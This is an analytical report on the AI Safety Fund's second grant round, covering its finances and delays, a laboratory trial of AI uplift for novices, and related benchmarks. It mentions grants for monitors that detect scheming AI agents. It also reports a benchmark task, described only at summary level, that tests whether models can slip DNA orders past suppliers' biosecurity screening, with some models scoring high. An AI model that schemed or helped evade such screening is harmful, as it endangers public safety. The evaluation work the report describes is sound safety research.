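The Forum awarded the Fund's second round of grants in November 2025, nine to ten months after the last open call closed, and announced them on 11 December. It funded 11 of the more than 100 proposals submitted to the three calls. The awards total more than $5.2 million. The average grant, about $473,000, is very close to the midpoint of the range that Meridian had advertised for biosecurity and cybersecurity projects.

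### The 11 awards

The Frontier Model Forum published the recipients' names and project titles, but not the size of each grant or which call for proposals it came from. The fields in this table are therefore a best guess based on the titles.

| Field | Recipient | Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | AI-driven detection of "protein mimetic" biological threats |
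| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed with AI |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Comparison of people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study on "ICS" |
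| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that watch AI agents for scheming |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute | Oversight of networks of agents |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of agents |
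| Unclear | FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |

ICS usually stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power plants. An AI system is scheming when it secretly pursues aims that its developers or users don't share. The titles of the FutureHouse and SecureBio projects don't mention biology, but both groups specialise in it. SecureBio's project could equally be classed under AI agents.

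Seven of the 11 titles describe tests or measurements of what AI can do. The other four are about detection, monitoring, oversight and how agents regulate each other. Only about half of the subjects in the calls were tests, so the round was closer to the Fund's original purpose than the calls had been.

Several subjects from the calls don't appear in any title, including cryptographic identities for agents and the removal of dangerous knowledge from models. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists synthetic content among the risks the round addresses, but no title mentions AI-generated media. Perhaps few people applied with good ideas on these subjects. A project may also cover more than its title suggests.

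Nemesys Insights plans to run an uplift study and build a benchmark with one grant. Even a modest uplift study could use up the maximum of $600,000, so either Nemesys received more than the average grant or its study is small.

### A calendar of the Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page dates the first round's announcement to 1 April 2024. That date, the Fund's notices and Meridian's tax records together give a fairly complete calendar.

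| Date | Event | Months after launch (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 October 2023 | The companies launch the Fund | 0 |
| 1 April 2024 | The Forum announces the first round, without names | 5 |
| November 2024 | The Fund names the first 12 recipients | 13 |
| 18 November 2024 | The first two open calls begin | 13 |
| 31 January 2025 | The last open call closes | 15 |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces its closure | 19 |
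| 11 June 2025 | Meridian Prime sends the Forum $7 million | 20 |
| November 2025 | The Forum awards the second round | 25 |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names the 11 recipients | 26 |

The public could first see who had received grants about 13 months after the launch. Over its first 25 months the Fund awarded $9.2 million, an average of about $368,000 a month, but all the awards came in two batches about 19 months apart.

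The Fund's problem was the long wait between a proposal and a decision, not the amount it gave out. It averaged about $4.4 million a year, more than twice the $1.5 million to $2 million a year in Foresight Institute's late 2024 notice, *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*.

### When the money moved

Meridian Prime's tax data, reproduced by Siviq, suggest that payment may have come long after the awards, at least in the first round.

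In the year to September 2024, Meridian Prime took in $13.1 million and spent $1.9 million. It reported paying no grants, although the first round had been announced six months before the year ended. It finished the year with $10.7 million in cash, and others owed it a further $2.5 million.

The zero has a few possible explanations. Meridian Prime may have treated the recipients as contractors and recorded their payments under other expenses, but those payments can't have exceeded $1.9 million, less than half of the $4 million it had promised. The Meridian Institute, which also took donations for the Fund, could have paid some recipients from its own accounts. Or the recipients may have had to wait until after September for their money. Whichever is right, Meridian Prime had probably not paid most of the first round half a year after the announcement.

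These totals also cover Meridian Prime's other projects, so the $13.1 million cannot be read as the size of the Fund, or the $1.9 million as its running costs. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile on a website about non-profits, lists $1 million from Founders Pledge for general support and $1 million from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation for the AI Safety Fund. The Schmidt donation is the third whose size is public. Impala names the Rockefeller Foundation among Meridian Prime's funders in 2025.

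Nearly every figure is zero in Meridian Prime's next and final filing, which should have shown what happened to the first-round grants after September 2024. Meridian Prime explained that it had lost key financial staff and access to its financial management system during its closure. Outsiders can't trace those payments unless the recipients publish their own records.

The filing lists the assets that Meridian Prime gave away as it closed. Meridian Prime sent the Forum $7 million on 11 June 2025 and another $554,260 on 12 August. Those two transfers made up 92% of the money on the list. The rest went to the Meridian Institute and to EarthShare, another charity.

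So the Forum received the Fund's cash itself, rather than directing money held by another charity. The $7 million arrived before the Forum's financial year ended on 30 June, so it should appear in its tax filing for that year. The Forum's annual report gives operating revenue of only $3 million for the same period, presumably because it excludes the Fund's money.

The Forum did not make clear when it paid the second-round grants. It wrote on 11 December that the 11 recipients "have received" more than $5 million, which would mean it paid them within weeks of the decision, but it used "awarded" in its annual report. Funders often pay for year-long projects in instalments, so some of the money may have gone out during 2026.

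### What is left

Meserole's figure of more than $10 million allocated through the Fund is at least $800,000 higher than the two rounds can explain.

Meserole may have included money from outside the Fund. The annual report also mentions "direct funding to grantees", and the Forum helped Sentinel Bio pay for the laboratory trial with novices. If the Forum covered half of that trial's estimated cost of $1.9 million, the total would be just under $10.2 million, but this is a guess because the Forum hasn't published its share. Meserole may also have been loosely describing the size of the Fund, counting all the money set aside for research, whether or not anyone had received it.

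The Forum has also given two figures for the Fund's size, "over $10 million" and $12 million. The transfers from Meridian Prime support the higher figure. If Meridian paid the first round in full and then passed on $7.55 million, at least $11.55 million went through the Fund.

Subtracting both rounds from $12 million leaves $2.8 million. Subtracting only the second round from the cash the Forum received leaves about $2.35 million. The lower figure is probably closer to what remained, because it excludes whatever Meridian charged for running the Fund. The difference, about $450,000, is just under 4% of $12 million, which would be a believable fee for a year and a half of administration.

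Either figure could still be too high, because the Forum has its own costs and may have taken on unpaid instalments from the first round. Either figure could also be too low if a donor made a late payment directly to the Forum. At the average size of a second-round grant, $2.35 million would pay for about five more projects.

There is no sign that the Forum awarded any of this money in the first eight months of 2026. Its page about the Fund still listed only two rounds in August, and in September its publications page had no news of the Fund dated after 11 December 2025. The Forum was still updating the site, where it published six issue briefs on other subjects, such as security for AI agents, in the first seven months of 2026.

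Most of a year without an announcement seems inconsistent with the Forum's statement that the remaining money was for "urgent bottlenecks", although the Forum could have made grants that it had not yet announced. The Fund had already taken months to name its first recipients.

Another open competition also looks unlikely. Before the second round, the page invited researchers to fill in a form if they wanted to take part in future rounds. The August 2026 version has no such invitation.

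### Ten months against eight weeks

The call for proposals on AI agents closed last, and its applicants waited 39 to 43 weeks for the awards, depending on which day in November the Forum made them. Applicants for biosecurity or cybersecurity grants had sent in their proposals 11 days earlier. The public announcement came about 45 weeks after the last deadline.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, promises decisions within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline. At that speed, the Fund would have decided on its last applications by 28 March 2025, more than six weeks before Meridian announced that it was closing.

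The comparison with Foresight is uneven because the Fund made larger grants, and a funder can reasonably take longer over those. Foresight's annual budget works out to between $375,000 and $500,000 a quarter, roughly what the Fund gave a single recipient.

Size alone doesn't rule out a quick decision, though. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Astralis aims to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight. The initial application takes less than an hour, so weak proposals take little time to write or review. But the call closed only on 23 October 2026, and most of the work it wants to fund concerns policy and institutions, which is easier to review than a study of dangerous pathogens.

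The *Systemic Safety Grants* call from Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is a closer match in timing. It closed on 26 November 2024, eight weeks before the Fund's first two deadlines. Applicants had to provide a detailed budget and information for background checks, and their proposals went through peer review. The institute's later Challenge Fund is more useful for comparing speed, because its target was a decision four weeks after a full application.

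These are all targets, which funders sometimes miss. The Fund named its first recipients four months later than planned. But a funder that took twice as long as Foresight promises would still have finished in 16 weeks, well under half the time that the Fund's applicants waited.

### Where the ten months went

Meridian's closure explains only part of the wait. Meridian held all the proposals for 14 weeks before it announced it was shutting down. The $7 million reached the Forum 30 days later. Another 20 to 25 weeks, more than half of the total wait, passed before the awards.

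| Period | Who had the proposals | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January to 12 May 2025 | Meridian | 14 weeks |
| 12 May to 11 June 2025 | Meridian, while closing | 4 weeks |
| 11 June to November 2025 | The Forum, or both during the handover | 20 to 25 weeks |

This division is slightly unfair to the Forum. The money may have arrived before the files did, and the last transfer came only on 12 August. In its notice about the handover, the AI Safety Fund still said the move would happen "soon", and told applicants that the Forum would announce the results. If the Forum had to start reviewing from scratch in mid-August, it took a respectable 12 to 16 weeks.

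Reading the proposals shouldn't have taken ten months. If three reviewers each spent two hours on each of 100 proposals, the work would take 600 hours, or three full-time weeks for a team of five. Outside experts usually fit reviews around their jobs, so those three weeks could easily become two months.

Both organisations were also new to this work. Before the Fund, Meridian Prime had filed only the short tax return meant for very small charities. The Forum hired its first employee apart from Meserole in March 2024, according to its first tax filing, reproduced by Siviq. Inexperience is a good excuse for a slow start in 2024 but a weaker one for the second half of 2025, when the Forum had been operating for two years. Still, it had never run a grant competition and was presumably still small. Its staff also had plenty of other work, as the Forum published four substantial documents on AI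 safety between mid-June and early August 2025.

A plan for testing whether a chatbot can help someone acquire a pathogen may itself contain dangerous ideas, and a funder would want specialists to check it before funding it. These checks could explain a delay to the biosecurity projects, but not why the University of Toronto waited just as long for a grant to study how groups of AI agents regulate each other. The Forum could have announced the awards for agent research first and the sensitive ones later.

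Several ordinary delays most likely came one after another. Meridian was running out of money while it was meant to be reviewing proposals, and the Forum then took over a competition it hadn't designed. Neither organisation has published dates for the stages of its review, so the blame can't be divided more exactly.

### What the wait cost

AI models changed a great deal while the proposals were waiting. In that time, SecureBio published its virology results and Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4. A January proposal to test whether models were approaching expert level would have been partly outdated by November.

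Because of the 12-month clause in the Fund's definition of a frontier model, a delay this long could leave a team unable to use the model it had planned around for most of its project. If a better model came out in February 2025, a team that had planned around January's best model could use that older model only until February 2026. A one-year project that started in April 2025 could use it for the first ten months. A project that started in December 2025 could use it for only about two months, and the team would then have to plan again with a newer model.

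Delays affect benchmarks least, because they can be run on any model. Apollo Research's monitors would need recordings of how the latest agents behave, but a company that builds monitors has to keep up with new agents anyway. The uplift studies are affected most, because their participants work with particular models and the researchers can't change models halfway through without spoiling the comparison.

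Because they started late, the recipients could test the models of late 2025 and 2026, which are more capable than the ones they had planned for. Their results may be more relevant when they appear than results from an earlier start would be by then. But the delay deprived developers and governments of information they could have had in the meantime. A one-year project that began soon after the awards would finish around the end of 2026, almost two years after the proposal.

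The delay probably affected small organisations most in their staffing. A university can usually keep a researcher busy for ten months while a grant is pending. A small firm may have to take other work or let someone go, and the specialist named in the proposal may no longer be available when the money comes. About nine in ten applicants were unsuccessful, and they had to keep their plans open for as long as the winners did.

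Meridian Prime reported $238,234 in investment income for the year to September 2024, presumably in large part from donations to the Fund that had not yet been paid out. That would cover about half of an average second-round grant, if the Fund was allowed to keep it.

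## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio were funding a large trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It announced the trial alongside the Fund's two biology benchmarks, while applicants to the Fund's open calls were still waiting for an answer.

The Fund's money probably didn't go into the trial. In their results paper, Hong and colleagues thank the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation for grants and don't mention the Fund. The timing also makes this unlikely, because the trial began on 26 June 2025, only 15 days after the Fund's $7 million reached the Forum. A little doubt remains because the Packard Foundation is also a donor to the Fund, and the Forum gave the Fund's email address for questions about the announcement.

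The trial still matters for judging the Fund's benchmarks, which test only written answers.

### Eight weeks without instructions

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, until 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

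An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals probably don't explain the results.

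The team blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the other group's laptops and network. Four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI anyway. Excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. To avoid creating a hazard, the team used a virus that doesn't cause disease and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

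Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. After the trial, the team lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had been working with too little DNA to reach it. The team made this change before they knew which group it would benefit.

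### Four successes against five

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, gives a narrower range of 0.69 to 2.4. The team calculated this range with a statistical model, built after the trial, that uses the results of all five tasks to improve the estimate for the core three. It may well be the better estimate, but it doesn't come from the test the team had planned.

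### Why 153 people were too few

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. For two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 and the squared difference is 0.04, so the study needs about 79 people per group.

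If AI raised success from 5% to 10%, that would also be a doubling, but the study would need about 432 people per group to detect it. With 76 per group, the researchers would expect about four successes without AI and eight with it, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

Hong and colleagues had planned for something close to the first case. They aimed for 90% power and used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and so needs fewer people. Their pilot simulations were far too optimistic about two of the three core tasks.

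| Task | Expected, internet only | Expected, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The team had expected AI to help most with cloning, the one core task where the AI group did slightly worse.

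With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The trial therefore can't show that AI is useless to novices, but it does exclude the very large effect that the team had planned for. Four successes out of 77 imply a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13% for similar people working under the same conditions with the same models, which is far below 40%. A doubling from 5% to 10% is still quite possible, and it could matter for security because it would mean 50 more successes if 1,000 people tried.

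### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including pipetting (82% against 78%) and RNA measurement (10% against 7%). Among all participants, none of the differences in success on the cell culture, cloning, virus and RNA tasks was statistically significant. The difference on cell culture was closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

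Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 80% with AI and 63% without. I am cautious about this result.

The team compared the groups on four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and four independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Excluding participants who dropped out can also undo the balance that random assignment creates.

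Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. The steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who completes an early step can be counted again at the next one. In a further analysis, the team estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Their combined estimate is that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but this conclusion depends on analyses the team did after the trial.

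### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The simplest explanation for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work is that people can't learn manual skills from text. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them between the second week and the eighth.

Another possibility is that the novices used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. The trial researcher who wrote METR's account thinks people may need longer to learn to use AI well, and that outside developers may take months to build useful tools on a new model. If either is true, the trial would understate what AI can do for a determined user.

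Participants in the trial who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in the institute's internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding establishes whether heavier use helps, because participants chose how much to use AI. Someone may ask many questions because they are diligent or because their work is going badly.

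The participants' chat transcripts and notebooks are more informative. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, uses them to re-examine the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to compare DNA sequences and choose the fragments that would fit together. AI should have been especially useful for this step because it can be done entirely on a computer.

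In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right fragments, but many had also requested wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

That raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. The higher figure may be too high, since people who worked out the right fragments were probably also more careful at the bench. Even so, many participants had failed before manual skill could matter, and in the transcripts the models often gave them wrong advice.

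Active Site had chosen the models partly for their scores on benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of cloning problems. Good scores on expert-written questions didn't guarantee good advice to a novice, even on a problem that needed no laboratory. This limitation is separate from the usual objection that question benchmarks don't test manual skill.

It also means that better models could change the result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. SecureBio built the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that AI's knowledge matters in practice, but the notebook evidence is specific and hard to dismiss.

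Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group managed the cell culture task without AI or a teacher, but only one in 15 completed all three core tasks, even in a laboratory that Active Site had equipped for them.

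### Do benchmark scores predict laboratory work?

AI helps novices with written problems. Zhang and colleagues measured a fourfold gain in accuracy, although novices with AI still scored only just over 17%. The gain didn't extend to a set of long-form virology tasks, where people scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

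*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares Zhang and colleagues' results with those of the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This reading is reasonable, but the two studies used different people, tasks and models. A stronger test would have the same people work on the same problem on paper and then in the laboratory.

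For now, a high benchmark score is good evidence that a model can help a novice answer questions, but weak evidence that the novice will finish the laboratory work. It may be stronger evidence that people with some training will finish, since, according to the review, they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The trial couldn't test this properly because it excluded people with a lot of experience.

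### Funders on the review board

Before the trial began, the Forum said that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. The precaution made sense because evidence that AI greatly helps novices could encourage misuse. The board approved publication, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session.

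The board was less independent than the announcement suggested, because two of its ten members represented funders, one from the Forum and one from Sentinel Bio. Staff from all six of the Forum's member companies also helped design or run the trial, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its design or conduct.

The main result was convenient for AI companies because it made their models look less dangerous than many people had feared. The trial was registered in advance and assessed blind, so it is hard to see how a funder could have biased the result. But these safeguards wouldn't have stopped the board from withholding a more alarming result.

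### What a repeat would need

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, but there were too few of them to conclude much from this.

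After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change that seems reasonable for a single trial with nine successes.

The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their finding that newer models give better cloning advice, so the figures may be too low. If the forecasts are right, another trial of the same size would probably miss the improvement, because detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 650 people per group.

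METR's author wants trials like this roughly every six months and notes that adding another model is cheap once a team has recruited its participants. Adding participants would cost much more. A team could instead allow more time or use easier tasks, so that more people succeed and a smaller trial can detect a difference. Active Site says it intends to repeat the work, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

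## What the second-round projects have produced so far

The second round has led to at least two published benchmarks, both from a laboratory at the University of Toronto that names the Fund among its supporters. SecureBio has published a test of AI agents that closely matches the title of its project, but doesn't credit the Fund for it.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little that helps trace the projects' results, and its page about the Fund reported none in August 2026. The other nine teams may have published work that the Forum hasn't mentioned. Even one-year projects that began soon after the awards would not finish until around the end of 2026.

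### SecureBio's agents in the laboratory

SecureBio's grant is for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Its published work that best fits this purpose is the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench). In ABC-Bench, an agent gets a computer with biology software and has to complete a task, whereas in SecureBio's earlier virology test, a model picks out correct statements.

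*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for AI agents. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a given longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program for a laboratory robot to join the pieces. Screening Evasion tests whether it can get a DNA order past suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences. The team has withheld the prompt for that task.

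SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes handling viral DNA as a crucial step towards engineering a dangerous virus. Its three tasks cover parts of that step. Software grades the answers and gives partial credit, so experts don't have to read them as they do for the first round's bacterial benchmark.

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task.

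| | Fragment Design | Liquid Handling Robot | Screening Evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71%* | 93% | Refused over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%* | 100% | Refused all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%* | 90% | Refused all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% | Refused all |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% | 44% |
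| Human experts (average) | 33% | 20% | 22% |

An asterisk means the model refused at least half of the samples. The averages exclude refusals, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design covers at most half of the samples.

The experts had a doctorate in biology or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python. They worked without AI for up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each task they finished, so their pay for the whole comparison came to about $7,000.

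Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. This can only apply where the models answered, and on two of the tasks, Fragment Design and Screening Evasion, the median expert probably scored close to zero. For Fragment Design, the published average, standard error and percentile ranks are almost exactly what would result if one of the 12 experts scored 100%, four scored 75%, and seven scored zero. The figures for Screening Evasion imply a similar split, with about seven of 13 experts at or near zero.

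It seems unlikely that most of these biologists knew so little. Some of them made programming mistakes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand rather than with a script. The benchmark is good evidence that agents can do these jobs by writing code, but much weaker evidence that they understand the biology better than experts do.

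The refusals may matter more for security than the scores. The Screening Evasion prompt hid the purpose of the task, but the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test detected the danger and refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored highest on that task, rarely or never refused. The test can't show whether GPT-5.4 is better or worse than Gemini at evading the checks, because GPT-5.4 refused.

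### Three runs on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person gave the model photographs of the robot's deck, the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to compile, the person pasted in the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one attempt.

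All three runs produced the right DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing. Three successes out of three are still compatible with a true success rate of only about 30%. The team also used the test DNA that came with the kit, so the model didn't have to design any fragments.

In the laboratory trial with novices, many people with AI help asked for the wrong DNA fragments. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation of models, scored 96% on Fragment Design when it had precise instructions and software to check its work. The two tasks weren't identical, but the contrast suggests some of the novices' trouble came from how they used the models. Novices who let an agent do the design work might do better than those who ask a chatbot for advice.

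### Did the Fund pay for ABC-Bench?

Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations". The AI Safety Fund could be one of those, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

This grant can't have paid for the early work on *ABC-Bench*. Anthropic had already used the benchmark's tasks by May 2025, six months before the award, and OpenAI used them that summer. An earlier version also appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The grant might have paid for the tests of 2026 models, which came after the award.

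SecureBio has other work that fits the grant's title. Its *2025 in Review* describes ABLE, a benchmark from that year that tests whether agents can use specialised biological AI models, for example to redesign viral proteins. The agents could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent in other ways. SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard with its scores for models from nine companies, so outsiders can follow the results even when they can't see the questions.

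### The other biology projects

Faculty AI proposed automated red-teaming for biosecurity, in which software usually writes and varies the attacks. The hard part in biology is judging the answers, because a program can easily detect that a model has answered a forbidden question, but it may take a specialist to decide whether the answer would work.

FutureHouse's project is a set of benchmarks for experiments designed with AI. Several experiments may answer the same question equally well, so FutureHouse can't grade a model's plan against a single correct answer. ABC-Bench avoids this problem by checking whether DNA fragments meet fixed requirements, but few experimental plans are that easy to check.

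The California Institute of Technology is developing BioSentinel, a detector for "protein mimetic" threats. The term presumably refers to proteins that act like a known toxin or part of a pathogen but have a different sequence, so checks that look for similar sequences could miss them. If so, BioSentinel would defend against a problem close to the one ABC-Bench measures. It could be valuable if Gemini's score on Screening Evasion is a sign of what agents can do.

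The Forum has announced no results from these three projects.

### Cybersecurity

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign proposed tests of agents that can interact with a computer. Such an agent can respond to its own mistakes, much as o4-mini-high responded to the robot's error messages. A model that writes faulty attack code in a chat window might therefore succeed once it can run the code and read the errors, in which case tests of single answers would underestimate its ability.

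Morgan State University's project compares how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. If those operations include both attack and defence, the results could show whether the tools help attackers or defenders more.

Nemesys Insights is combining a benchmark with an uplift study, both apparently about industrial control systems. The team could then check the benchmark against the results of people in the study, but others would benefit only if Nemesys published both sets of results together.

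The Forum hasn't announced any results from the cybersecurity projects either.

### Paying to punish a free rider

The University of Toronto's grant funds research on how groups of AI agents are regulated by sanctioning, in which agents spend their own resources to reward or punish each other. The Forum lists only the university, but Zhijing Jin's Jinesis AI Lab there studies this subject and names the Fund as a major funder in its newsletter.

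The lab's work relies heavily on the public goods game, which economists use to study free-riding. In a small version, three players each have one token and decide whether to put it in a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players share it equally.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
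| 0 | None | 1 |

("None" means there is no such player.) Each player does better by keeping the token, whatever the others do. But if all three keep their tokens, they end with 1 each when they could have had 1.5.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with seven agents, all using the same model, over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the pot grew by 60%. Agents first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each member of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another agent one token or took three away.

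Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions, and six contribute everything while the seventh contributes nothing. The free rider makes 47.4 tokens from the first stage, compared with 32 if it had contributed. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 29.4, less than it would have made by contributing. If only five of them do, it ends with 32.4, so free riding is still slightly profitable. Each agent is better off if the others spend the tokens on punishment, which creates a second free-rider problem.

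| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
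| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The four conventional models contributed more than any of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Llama's average was slightly above the 18.3 tokens in the human experiment that the team had adapted. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from only one run each. o3-mini also contributed more when it reasoned more, which complicates the paper's main claim. All the reasoning models came from one company, so its training methods, rather than reasoning, could be the cause of the difference.

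People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, including the one the punisher gives up. Punishment may therefore explain why Llama contributed the most but didn't earn the most. Llama agents made 46.8 tokens each a round, less than GPT-4o's 48.1. With the same contributions and no punishment, they would have made about 51, so punishment probably took about four tokens a round from each agent.

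This study matches the title of the Toronto grant better than anything else the lab has published, but the team finished its experiments about eight months before the Forum made the awards. The team ran them between January and 10 March 2025, around the time that applications for the agents call were due, and doesn't list the Fund among its supporters.

### CoopEval: which rules make agents cooperate?

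*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first of the two papers that credit the Fund, studies ways of sustaining cooperation other than punishment. It tested six models in four games, including the three-player public goods game described above. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

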